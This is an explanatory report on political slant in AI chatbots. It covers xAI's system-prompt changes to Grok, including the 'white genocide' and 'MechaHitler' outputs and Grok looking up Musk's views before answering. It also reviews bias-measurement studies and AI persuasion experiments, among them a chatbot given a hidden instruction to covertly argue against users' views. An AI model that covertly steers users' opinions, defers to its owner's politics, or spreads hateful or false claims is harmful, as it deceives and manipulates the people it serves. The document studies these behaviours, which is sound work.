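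The work ran on a single Nvidia H200 processor. The final version took more than 50 hours of computing, and Tam used over 1,000 hours to develop it. Much of that time went to analysis that someone who only wanted to tilt the answers could skip. Tam acknowledges that larger models may store partisanship differently and may resist such changes. The method requires access to a model's weights, which normally only the developer has for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The known changes to Grok mostly used a much simpler method.

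### Grok from February to July 2025

The first known case concerned Musk. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, and the reasoning it displayed included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, replied that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, that Musk had no part in it, and that xAI had reversed it. The company blamed a former OpenAI employee who, it said, had not absorbed its culture, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts. The instruction is a documented case of steering in the owner's interest, but there is no evidence that Musk asked for it.

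On May 14, 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. One user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay got a paragraph about attacks on white farmers. Musk and Trump had been promoting the genocide claim, which has no factual basis, around the same time. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, telling Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. In the statement, which IT-Online reprinted, xAI said the change violated its policies and values.

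xAI did not reveal who had made the change or what it said, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok told users that its instructions were to accept the genocide claim as real and bring it up even when nobody had asked. Its account is weak evidence, since models often invent such details. The replies themselves were less obedient than that. The one about baseball called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had described it as imagined. Whoever wrote the instruction managed to change the subject of Grok's replies, but did not get a full endorsement.

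The same week, Grok wrote that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI did not make clear whether the same modification had caused this. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing website GitHub, require a review before any employee could change them, and monitor Grok constantly.

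The next changes followed public complaints from Musk. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On July 4, he said xAI had improved Grok significantly.

Two days later, xAI added instructions to the published prompt that Grok should assume subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and should not avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Users soon noticed a difference. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. She wrote that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the new instructions.

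On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white activism. xAI disabled it on X that evening and hurriedly added an output filter, saying it was taking steps to block hate speech before Grok could post it. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI later gave a different technical explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes. A software update late on July 7 had accidentally brought back old instructions about how Grok should treat users' posts on X, and these stayed active for 16 hours. Many news reports instead blamed the new line about politically incorrect claims. Both may have contributed. The old instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, so they pushed it in much the same direction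 as the new line.

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison compared xAI's explanation with the prompts on GitHub and found that the sentence xAI blamed did not appear anywhere in their history. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended automating this. The promise xAI made in May had therefore given outsiders only part of what Grok was reading. They could learn a lot from the lines on GitHub, but could not assume that Grok had no other instructions.

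On July 12, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. He added that the next model should be much better, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. The post is the clearest evidence that the owner personally worked on the instructions. He said he was trying to keep Grok from being either "woke" or a Hitler admirer, so the post does not show that he wrote the line about politically incorrect claims, but it does make it hard to argue that xAI changed its prompts without him.

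### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

Grok 4 came out on July 9, and users soon saw it looking up Musk's views before it answered political questions. Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas, and cited his position in its reasoning log. Others saw similar searches for questions on abortion and immigration. A question about the best type of mango did not trigger such a search, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

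The system prompt included an instruction to find sources representing all sides of a controversy, but no instruction to consult Musk. Willison's explanation was that Grok had learned in training that xAI made it and that Musk owned xAI, and that it used his opinions as a guide to its own. The wording of the question also mattered. When a user asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a longer answer with arguments on both sides.

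xAI largely confirmed this explanation. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. This resembles the employee who guesses what the owner would like, except that here the software made the guess.

On July 15, xAI added a rule to Grok's prompt that answers must come from its "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI also instructed Grok not to trust the web or X about its own identity, because when asked for its surname, it had searched the web, found jokes about its earlier posts and answered "MechaHitler". xAI had also said it was working on a fix to the model itself, since a prompt can forbid a behavior without removing it from the weights.

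### What the New York Times measured

In the summer of 2025, the *New York Times* tested how far these changes had shifted Grok's answers. It used 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters put the questions to Grok through the API, adding one of xAI's earlier system prompts each time. This let them recreate older versions of the public chatbot and compare them.

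By July 11, the updates had shifted answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers had shifted to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage of the article on FlowingData, a website about statistics.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. This does not directly contradict Grok's June statement that right-wing violence was more deadly, because incidents and deaths are different measures, but it gave readers the opposite impression of which side was worse.

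The timing also suggests that xAI was responding to events. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers had grown more conservative since May, except when the first update after the antisemitic posts moved them sharply left. xAI reversed that shift within days. On July 8, Grok answered that there were potentially infinite genders. By July 11, after an instruction not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it answered that there were two.

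These results show that a developer can shift many political answers within days at almost no cost, but only imprecisely. If xAI wanted to move Grok to the right on every question, it got the opposite on about 14 of the 41. One possible reason is that the instructions were about trusting the media and being politically incorrect, and did not tell Grok what to think about abortion, so its training may have mattered more than the prompt on those questions. Another is that telling a model to reason independently makes it rely more on its training, which leaned left on social issues. The test does not show which explanation is right.

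The *Times* also tested a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without the public instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. So the public instructions, rather than the training, caused most of the difference between Grok and its competitors on these questions. This also fits Musk's complaint about the underlying model. He had bought a great deal of computing power to build an alternative to "woke" chatbots, but without those instructions the model answered much like them.

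Willison's discovery shows a weakness in the test. Reporters could recreate old versions only from the prompts they had, and at least one set of instructions was missing from GitHub. The answers people received on X may have been further to the right, or more erratic, than those in the test. Users on X also ask leading questions and argue with Grok in public, while the *Times* asked standard questions one at a time.

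The strongest evidence linking Musk's wishes to a particular answer comes from another exchange. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Grok answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk objected and promised to "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, which Musk often warns about, according to WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station. The complaint, the promise and the new answer are all public. The claim that Musk told staff to make the change is an inference, but no other explanation accounts as well for how quickly the answer moved to one of his favourite subjects.

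### Grok in 2026

Outsiders know less about how SpaceX steers the current versions. 林 (2026) reported in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that the version Convovo tested in October was Grok 4.7. The roughly 1,240 unreadable tokens in each request may only be directions for using the search tool, which can easily run to that length, or they may include rules about sources or politics. Although some of the prompts have been published, outsiders still cannot see all of Grok's instructions.

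Grok still criticises its owner. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Grok rebuked Musk on X for being friendly with a Nazi there. If Musk has tried to make Grok loyal to him personally, he has not fully succeeded. But one reply is weak evidence of how Grok answers questions about taxes or immigration, and a developer could tolerate such replies while steering everything else.

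### Do other executives steer their models?

The America First Policy Institute says there is evidence that AI executives deliberately bias their models, and cites an exchange on X about Trump's April 2025 tariffs. Critics had accused Trump's team of using ChatGPT to calculate the tariff rates. The investor Paul Graham suggested to Sam Altman that OpenAI bias the model toward "better policies", and Altman replied, "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it".

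The reply seems more like a joke than the admission the institute takes it to be, since Graham was mocking the tariffs and "feature request" is what programmers call a suggestion from a customer. The brief cites no instruction to staff, no changed prompt and no before-and-after comparison of answers. A comparison would need care, because most economists oppose broad tariffs and ChatGPT would probably criticise them without any steering. Musk's promises to fix Grok are much better evidence of an owner's steering, because new instructions and different answers followed them.

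The institute's other main example is better documented. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of America's founders as black women and of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and refused to draw white people. Google apologised and explained that it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. Staff had changed the model deliberately, and it is fair to call their aim of showing diverse people a political choice. But Google did not intend to rewrite history, and the brief names no owner or executive who ordered the change for political reasons.

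Its authors rightly point out that people noticed because anyone can see that an image of a black woman as a founder of the United States is wrong, while an answer about affirmative action has no such obvious test. If the same kind of tuning affected Gemini's written answers, it could have lasted much longer. But the images do not show that the tuning affected the text, because a developer can tune an image generator separately from the model that writes text.

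The brief also mentions a Google model that invented criminal allegations against Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator. Without similar tests on many politicians of both parties, this one case cannot show that the model is slanted, let alone that its owner steered it.

The case against Anthropic is even weaker. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, issued a statement about companies that might distort their models' answers for ideological reasons. Its only example relies on a Fox News story about one Anthropic employee and a paper she wrote in 2023, according to a critical opinion article in The New Republic. The paper may reveal her opinions, but it is not evidence that anyone changed Claude to match them. According to the article, the statement mentions xAI only in a footnote about how companies advertise their accuracy.

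Among American developers, only xAI has a public record linking an owner's complaints about political answers to new instructions and different answers. This is partly because Musk argues with his chatbot in public and xAI has published some of its prompts. A quieter owner at a company that published no prompts would leave much less evidence, so the lack of known cases elsewhere is only weak reassurance.

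## Do AI models lean politically, and does the lean match the owner?

Most AI models, including some with conservative owners, give left-leaning answers to contested questions about American politics. How far they lean depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and a model that looks balanced in one test can rank last for balance in another. Researchers mainly use four methods: asking people to judge answers, sorting the arguments in each answer, forcing the model to choose a side, and sending it matched requests from opposite sides.

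### Asking people to judge the answers

The largest study of this kind is by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. The participants made 180,126 judgments about which way the answers leaned. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), a summary from Westwood's Polarization Research Lab.

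Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that participants saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Participants saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in those from Musk's xAI. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that even Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five main models in the late-summer rerun that placed Grok furthest left.

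One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and participants judged it left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for both positions and noted that the states disagree, and participants saw its answer as neutral. They saw an answer from Amazon's Nova as leaning fairly far right.

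The method captures what readers notice, and because the judges come from both parties, the researchers' own politics matter less. But readers cannot notice when an answer leaves out a fact they have never heard of, so the method may miss filtering. They may also mistake an accurate answer for a biased one. Hall accepts that what people find neutral is not always correct, and says that surveys this large are too expensive to run regularly.

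Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to take a neutral stance. Their answers then used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. Participants, especially Republicans, saw less slant in these answers. They also rated the answers as better and said they were more likely to consider using the model. A developer could therefore reduce perceived slant with a short instruction.

### Sorting the arguments

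In June 2026, the *Washington Post* put questions from that study to six newer models. A reporter sorted each answer by whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper also asked every question five times and used another AI model to sort the repeated answers. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

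The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 43% and Grok 4.3 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built the sixth model, Arya, on "conservative principles", but Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

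OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results, and Google said the same of Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room to give context, which was reasonable because the newspaper had limited every answer to 30 words. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes repeating the test on two of the models while removing the restrictions one by one.

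| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's instructions | 80% | 38% |
| Same, without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A question counted as "fringe" if fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. For example, the newspaper had asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Most Republicans would say no, so a "no" from a model does not favour the Democrats.

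The newspaper had also told the models not to give "the essay" a title. This minor instruction appeared to make answers more one-sided, perhaps because essays usually argue for something, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Sorting arguments is quick, and anybody can check the labels, but it records only whether an argument appears, not how much weight it gets. For the post, two newer AI models therefore graded the answers in the table's last row more strictly. They rated 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's as at least slightly favoring the left. Only 21% of GPT-5.5's answers, and none of Claude's, failed to treat right-leaning arguments seriously. GPT-5.5 leans left, but much less strongly than the newspaper's 80% suggests.

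### Forcing a choice

A model could mention both sides every time and still pick the left-wing policy whenever asked to choose. Researchers use forced-choice tests to detect such a preference. Many use the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and four levels of agreement. It scores respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

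*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models from Google and Alibaba on this questionnaire. It used 14 languages and sampled 300 combinations of wording, answer format, order of options and other details. Most of the models' average scores were left-wing and libertarian, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format changed the results substantially.

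They split this variation into two parts. If *C* is a model's position on one axis and *s* is a particular version of the test, then

Var(*C*) = E<sub>*s*</sub>[Var(*C* | *s*)] + Var<sub>*s*</sub>(E[*C* | *s*])

The first term measures how much the model's answers vary when the test stays the same. The second measures how far its average position moves when the test changes. Someone who gives the questionnaire once, in one wording, cannot measure the second term and may mistake an effect of the wording for a political opinion.

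A score in the centre can also be misleading. Debevc and colleagues changed the order and labels of the options and averaged the results, so a model that answered at random or always picked the first option would score in the centre. The smallest models scored near the centre, possibly because they were barely responding to the statements.

In October 2026, Convovo tested AI models on real candidates in nearly 500 midterm races, rather than on abstract statements. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a TechCrunch report, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races. Local opinion did not explain the choices. OpenAI's model picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

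These percentages measure how consistently a model favors the same side, not how strongly it leans. Suppose a model rated every Democrat 51 out of 100 and every Republican 49. If it had to name one, it would name the Democrat every time and score 100%, the same as a model that rated them 99 and 1.

According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI is right that the API is not ChatGPT, but its objection is incomplete because simple prompts could get around the apps' refusals. Still, few people would use such prompts. Parikh, who led the study, thinks the preference could also affect milder questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. Convovo's forced choices do not show whether it affects those questions.

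### Which sources the models choose

Both models searched the web before choosing. Grok's search results included X in 41% of answers, a conservative Christian voter guide in 39%, and the site of the conservative campaign group Turning Point Action in 23%. They also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. OpenAI's model relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

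Their search terms differed too. OpenAI's model tended to look up candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy. OpenAI's model sometimes searched only for the Democrat, while Grok was more likely to search for both candidates. Grok was also more likely to recommend the Democrat if the Republican faced a scandal such as sexual harassment claims.

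Parikh suspects that both models searched for support for a choice they already leaned towards. The rerun without web search supports this for OpenAI's model, which still preferred Democrats, but not for Grok, which mostly refused to choose. Grok's preference for Republicans seems to come from how it searches, and the unseen text in its requests may direct those searches.

Search can also narrow the range of news that people see. In May 2025, Minici, Consonni and colleagues asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics every day for a week and compared the results with Google News (*Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, 2025). Google News showed about 20 different outlets per topic, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini showed 11 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed 13. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed 15, but its difference from Google News was not statistically significant.

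The same two models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, chose more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, while Gemini chose slightly more left-leaning ones. This fits poorly with the survey of the same year, in which people judged OpenAI's answers the most left-leaning and Google's close to neutral. However, a model can take facts from a conservative newspaper and still write a left-leaning answer. In addition, earlier audits found that Google favours left-leaning outlets, so a selection to the right of Google's may be close to the centre.

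### Matched requests and the developers' own tests

A matched-prompt test gives a model the same task for each side, such as writing a persuasive essay for the Democrats' health policy and another for the Republicans'. Testers don't have to decide what a centrist answer would contain, and they can also see when a model writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. But the two requests may not be comparable. If the evidence for one position is much better, an honest model should write a better essay for it.

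Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for its Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5, and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the scores, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect the setup.

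Anthropic has continued to use the measure. Tokenfeed's *Claude will help you vote impartially it promises* gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card describing its tests of a new model, which includes a section on political even-handedness.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test covering 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. The grader penalises answers that present political opinions as the model's own, cover only one side, amplify the user's anger, dismiss the user's view or refuse without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst of OpenAI's older models scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal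 questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show any sign of political bias, but most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. If about 4% are political, roughly the share Zu found in public collections of conversations, as many as one in 400 political answers could show bias. The evaluation also leaves out web search, which seems to have determined most of Grok's choices in Convovo's test.

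Both companies used their own models as graders. Hall objects that a model may fail to detect a bias it shares, much as partisans rarely think they are biased. He also argues that the public has little reason to trust a company that evaluates itself. His research with Westwood and Grimmer found that models' ratings of slant often differ from people's.

As a partial check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the pairs, and it agreed with Claude 92% of the time. Human graders doing a similar task agreed only 85% of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that Claude was stricter than GPT-5 when both sides got a helpful answer but one was better argued, which is the kind of slant a reader would find hardest to notice.

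Two graders can also agree because they share a bias. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19% of far-left content but only 2% of far-right content. If a developer trained a model until such a grader rated its answers balanced, most people might place those answers on the right.

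Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test with a different grader. This does more to answer Hall's objection than a second grader chosen by Anthropic.

### Slant that a single answer does not reveal

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) used matched prompts to look for what it calls covert political bias. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms, from cover-ups of abuse to colonialism. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and carefully separated the religion from extremists and governments. Either answer is defensible on its own, but together they show a double standard that a user who asked only one of the questions would not see.

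The researchers built 50 pairs of subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or gun control and gun rights, and asked each model to argue for and against each subject. One score measures whether the tone and framing were equally fair to both subjects in a pair, and the other measures whether the answers were helpful. A model that hedges about everything scores well on fairness and badly on helpfulness, while a model that writes propaganda for anyone who asks does the opposite.

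Among the commercial models, Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average score, 67.5%, and Grok 4.3 had the lowest, 48.4%. A low score shows that a model treats the two sides differently, but not which side it favors.

Phan and colleagues then trained a small open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, to be more consistent. For each topic in the part of the training that dealt with tone, Gemini wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning example. Gemini also acted as judge, placing each new answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right) and separately rating how helpful it was. The training rewarded answers according to the product

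reward = *r*<sub>balance</sub> × *r*<sub>helpfulness</sub>

The first factor is highest at 3, the midpoint between the two examples. The formula multiplies the factors, so a perfectly balanced but useless answer gets no reward. For other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

After training on about 1,000 prompts, the model's score for fair framing rose from 21% to 62% and its score for helpfulness from 52% to 95%, as judged by GPT-5.5. Its score on Anthropic's public set of paired requests rose from 82% to 98%. The model learned balance from Gemini's examples, so it would have picked up any tilt in them. An owner who wanted a model that leaned right could presumably use the same training and move the target from 3 to 4.

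They also tested Anthropic's instructions to Claude about even-handedness. The instructions made Claude's framing fairer but its answers less helpful, by about the same amount. This qualifies Westwood and colleagues' finding that people prefer models told to be neutral. People comparing two short answers may like the more cautious one, but someone who needs a strong argument for a debate may not.

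### Why the tests disagree

The company Vetto tested long conversations instead of single answers. A simulated user talked politics with each model for 26 to 30 messages in 54 scenarios, and a panel of four models judged whether it stayed neutral. Vetto ranked Grok 4.3 first and Gemini 3.1 Pro last, almost the opposite of what the other tests suggest.

| Model | *Washington Post*: left-only answers (lower is better) | Phan and colleagues: average consistency | Phan and colleagues: Anthropic's paired requests | Vetto: passed on first attempt |
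|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 57% | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 57% | 90% | 34% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 48% | 53% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 56% | 82% | Not listed |

The results differ partly because the tests measure different behaviour. Gemini reliably gives two sides in 30 words, but it may give in to a user who keeps pushing. Grok may resist pressure in a long argument and still refuse one side's requests more often than the other's. The models also change quickly. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's paired prompts in 2025 and Grok 4.3 scored 53% in 2026, although differences in setup and grading may account for some of the drop. Most developers can therefore truthfully cite a test in which their model does well.

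Answers also vary by chance and with what the model remembers about the user. The Algorithms+Elections Project asked every question twice in each memory setting to subtract the variation that occurs even when the settings stay the same. The average effect of memory was small, but individual answers could change a lot. One Michigan Democrat, who cared most about protecting democracy, asked whom to support for the Senate. The answer scored 0 (neutral) with memory off, but with memory on it recommended the Democrat and scored −3, the most pro-Democratic score on the scale. Most of the other tests use a blank account or the API, so they would miss the effect of memory.

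### What would a neutral answer be?

The test results also differ because the testers define neutrality differently. Anthropic, like Phan and colleagues, looks for equal treatment, meaning that a model should help a conservative as well as it helps a liberal. The *Washington Post* checked whether both sides got space. Westwood and colleagues asked whether the public would consider an answer fair. A test could also check whether an answer is accurate, whichever side the facts favour.

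These standards often conflict. Gemini was the only model in the newspaper's test to offer an argument for conquering territory. That is balanced if each side deserves space, but it hardly reflects public opinion. A majority of Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, so a model that matched public opinion would lean toward keeping it, while one that gave each side equal space would not lean either way. An accurate summary of the economic research on tariffs would sound critical, and many of Trump's supporters would call it biased.

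Giving each side equal space works worst when the facts are clear. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and it answered that this was for each person to decide. Questions about voting procedures also have right answers. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now gets registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with election officials.

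A developer that wants its model to match public opinion has to choose which public. Conservatives in many countries accept government health insurance, which the *Washington Post*'s test scored as a left-wing position. Opinion also changes over time, so a model that stayed the same could appear to drift left as the Republican Party moved right. Phan and colleagues suggest that developers could aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that studies an issue before recommending a policy. Its conclusions might be better informed than poll results, but the developer would still choose which issues it considered.

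Some scholars reject the idea of neutrality because a middle position tends to benefit whoever is already stronger. Hall accepts that neutral answers can reinforce the status quo. A workable rule might require accuracy on questions of fact and equal treatment on questions of value. Somebody would still have to decide which questions are factual and which are about values, and people often argue about that when the subject is climate change or crime statistics.

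### Does the lean match the owner?

A model's political lean usually does not match its owner's. Musk gave more than $445 million to support Republicans in the 2026 midterms, yet people judged Grok's answers left-leaning in 2025, and in the *Washington Post*'s test a year later Grok still gave more left-only answers than right-only ones. In a 2025 test in Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, Grok's answers about Musk's companies were harsher than those of any other model tested. Gab wanted a conservative model, but the one it got mostly produces arguments for the left. DeepSeek is a Chinese company with no obvious reason to care about American health insurance, yet its model's answers resembled OpenAI's.

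Owners with such different interests have models that lean the same way, so the most likely explanation is something the models have in common. The LessWrong post suggests several possibilities, none of which requires an order from an owner. Developers train models to rely on academic journals and mainstream news, which on some issues support positions that Americans associate with Democrats. Training against bigotry may also steer models away from ordinary conservative opinions, because the two often appear together online. Developers' mostly liberal staff may not notice the resulting lean.

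Grok's candidate recommendations are the main exception, since they fit Musk's donations well. *The Decoder* points to another exception in the newspaper's test, where Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights that matched Musk's own. *The Decoder* infers that someone deliberately intervened. That is plausible, given what xAI did in 2025, but a model that answers many questions will sometimes agree with its owner by chance. The *New York Times* had stronger evidence of steering because it compared answers before and after known changes to Grok's instructions.

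People looking for a match between OpenAI's model and its leaders could find one whichever party the model chose. The model chose Democrats, and Sam Altman used to donate mainly to Democrats, though he has supported more Republicans in recent years and says he is not putting money into the 2026 elections. If the model had chosen Republicans, critics could have pointed to Brockman's pro-Trump donations.

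A model's answers may reflect its owner's business interests more than the owner's party loyalty. Minici and colleagues listed 68 news outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships. GPT-4o mini ranked these outlets higher than Claude, Gemini or Google News did, and gave them a larger share of its results. The reason may be innocent, such as OpenAI's search system having easier access to articles it has licensed. In Convovo's test, OpenAI's model again relied on companies that have content deals with OpenAI, including the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, while Grok often used Musk's X.

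## How far can a slanted model move opinion?

Whether a slanted answer changes anyone's mind depends largely on how the user encounters it. A chatbot can argue openly for a position, slip a view into unrelated conversations, as Grok did with "white genocide", or give slanted help to someone who asks about a policy or a candidate. Researchers have found large effects from open argument and very small ones from slipped-in remarks. The effect of slanted help falls in between, and it probably matters most for elections.

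### When a model argues openly

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with unusually persuasive people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

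AI moved average agreement by about 14 points compared with the control group. People recruited online moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. After they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, they still moved agreement by only 9.7 points.

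AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

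AI also increased donations when participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. It raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by less than 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations.

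A 14-point shift on such a scale shows how far opinions moved, not how many people changed sides. Everyone could move from 30 to 44 and still oppose the proposal, or from 45 to 59 and switch to supporting it. To learn about votes, researchers have to count the people who cross the middle. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for participants who started out opposed. Of these, 48% supported the proposal after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

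These experiments show how AI can affect people who sit through a long political argument, which few people do with a chatbot outside a paid study. Campaigns that text voters could use AI's persuasive ability more easily. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could then influence the contest by deciding which positions its model will argue for. A model that wrote much better messages for one party's campaign than for the other's could affect voters who had never used a chatbot.

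### When a model slips its view into other conversations

Velez and colleagues tested the secret approach in the summer of 2026. They built their own chatbot, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random. For some, they added a hidden instruction to the system prompt to argue briefly against that person's view of universal basic income, at most once per conversation and only where the subject fitted. The rest used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

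Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread around the average. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month was treated as a ballot measure, covert argument changed support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The range of uncertainty around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so covert argument may have won no votes.

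The effect's apparent size also depends on the unit. The open conversation moved people by about half a point on a five-point scale, equivalent to roughly 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. On the yes-or-no question, the shift was 21 people in a hundred, probably because many had been close to the middle.

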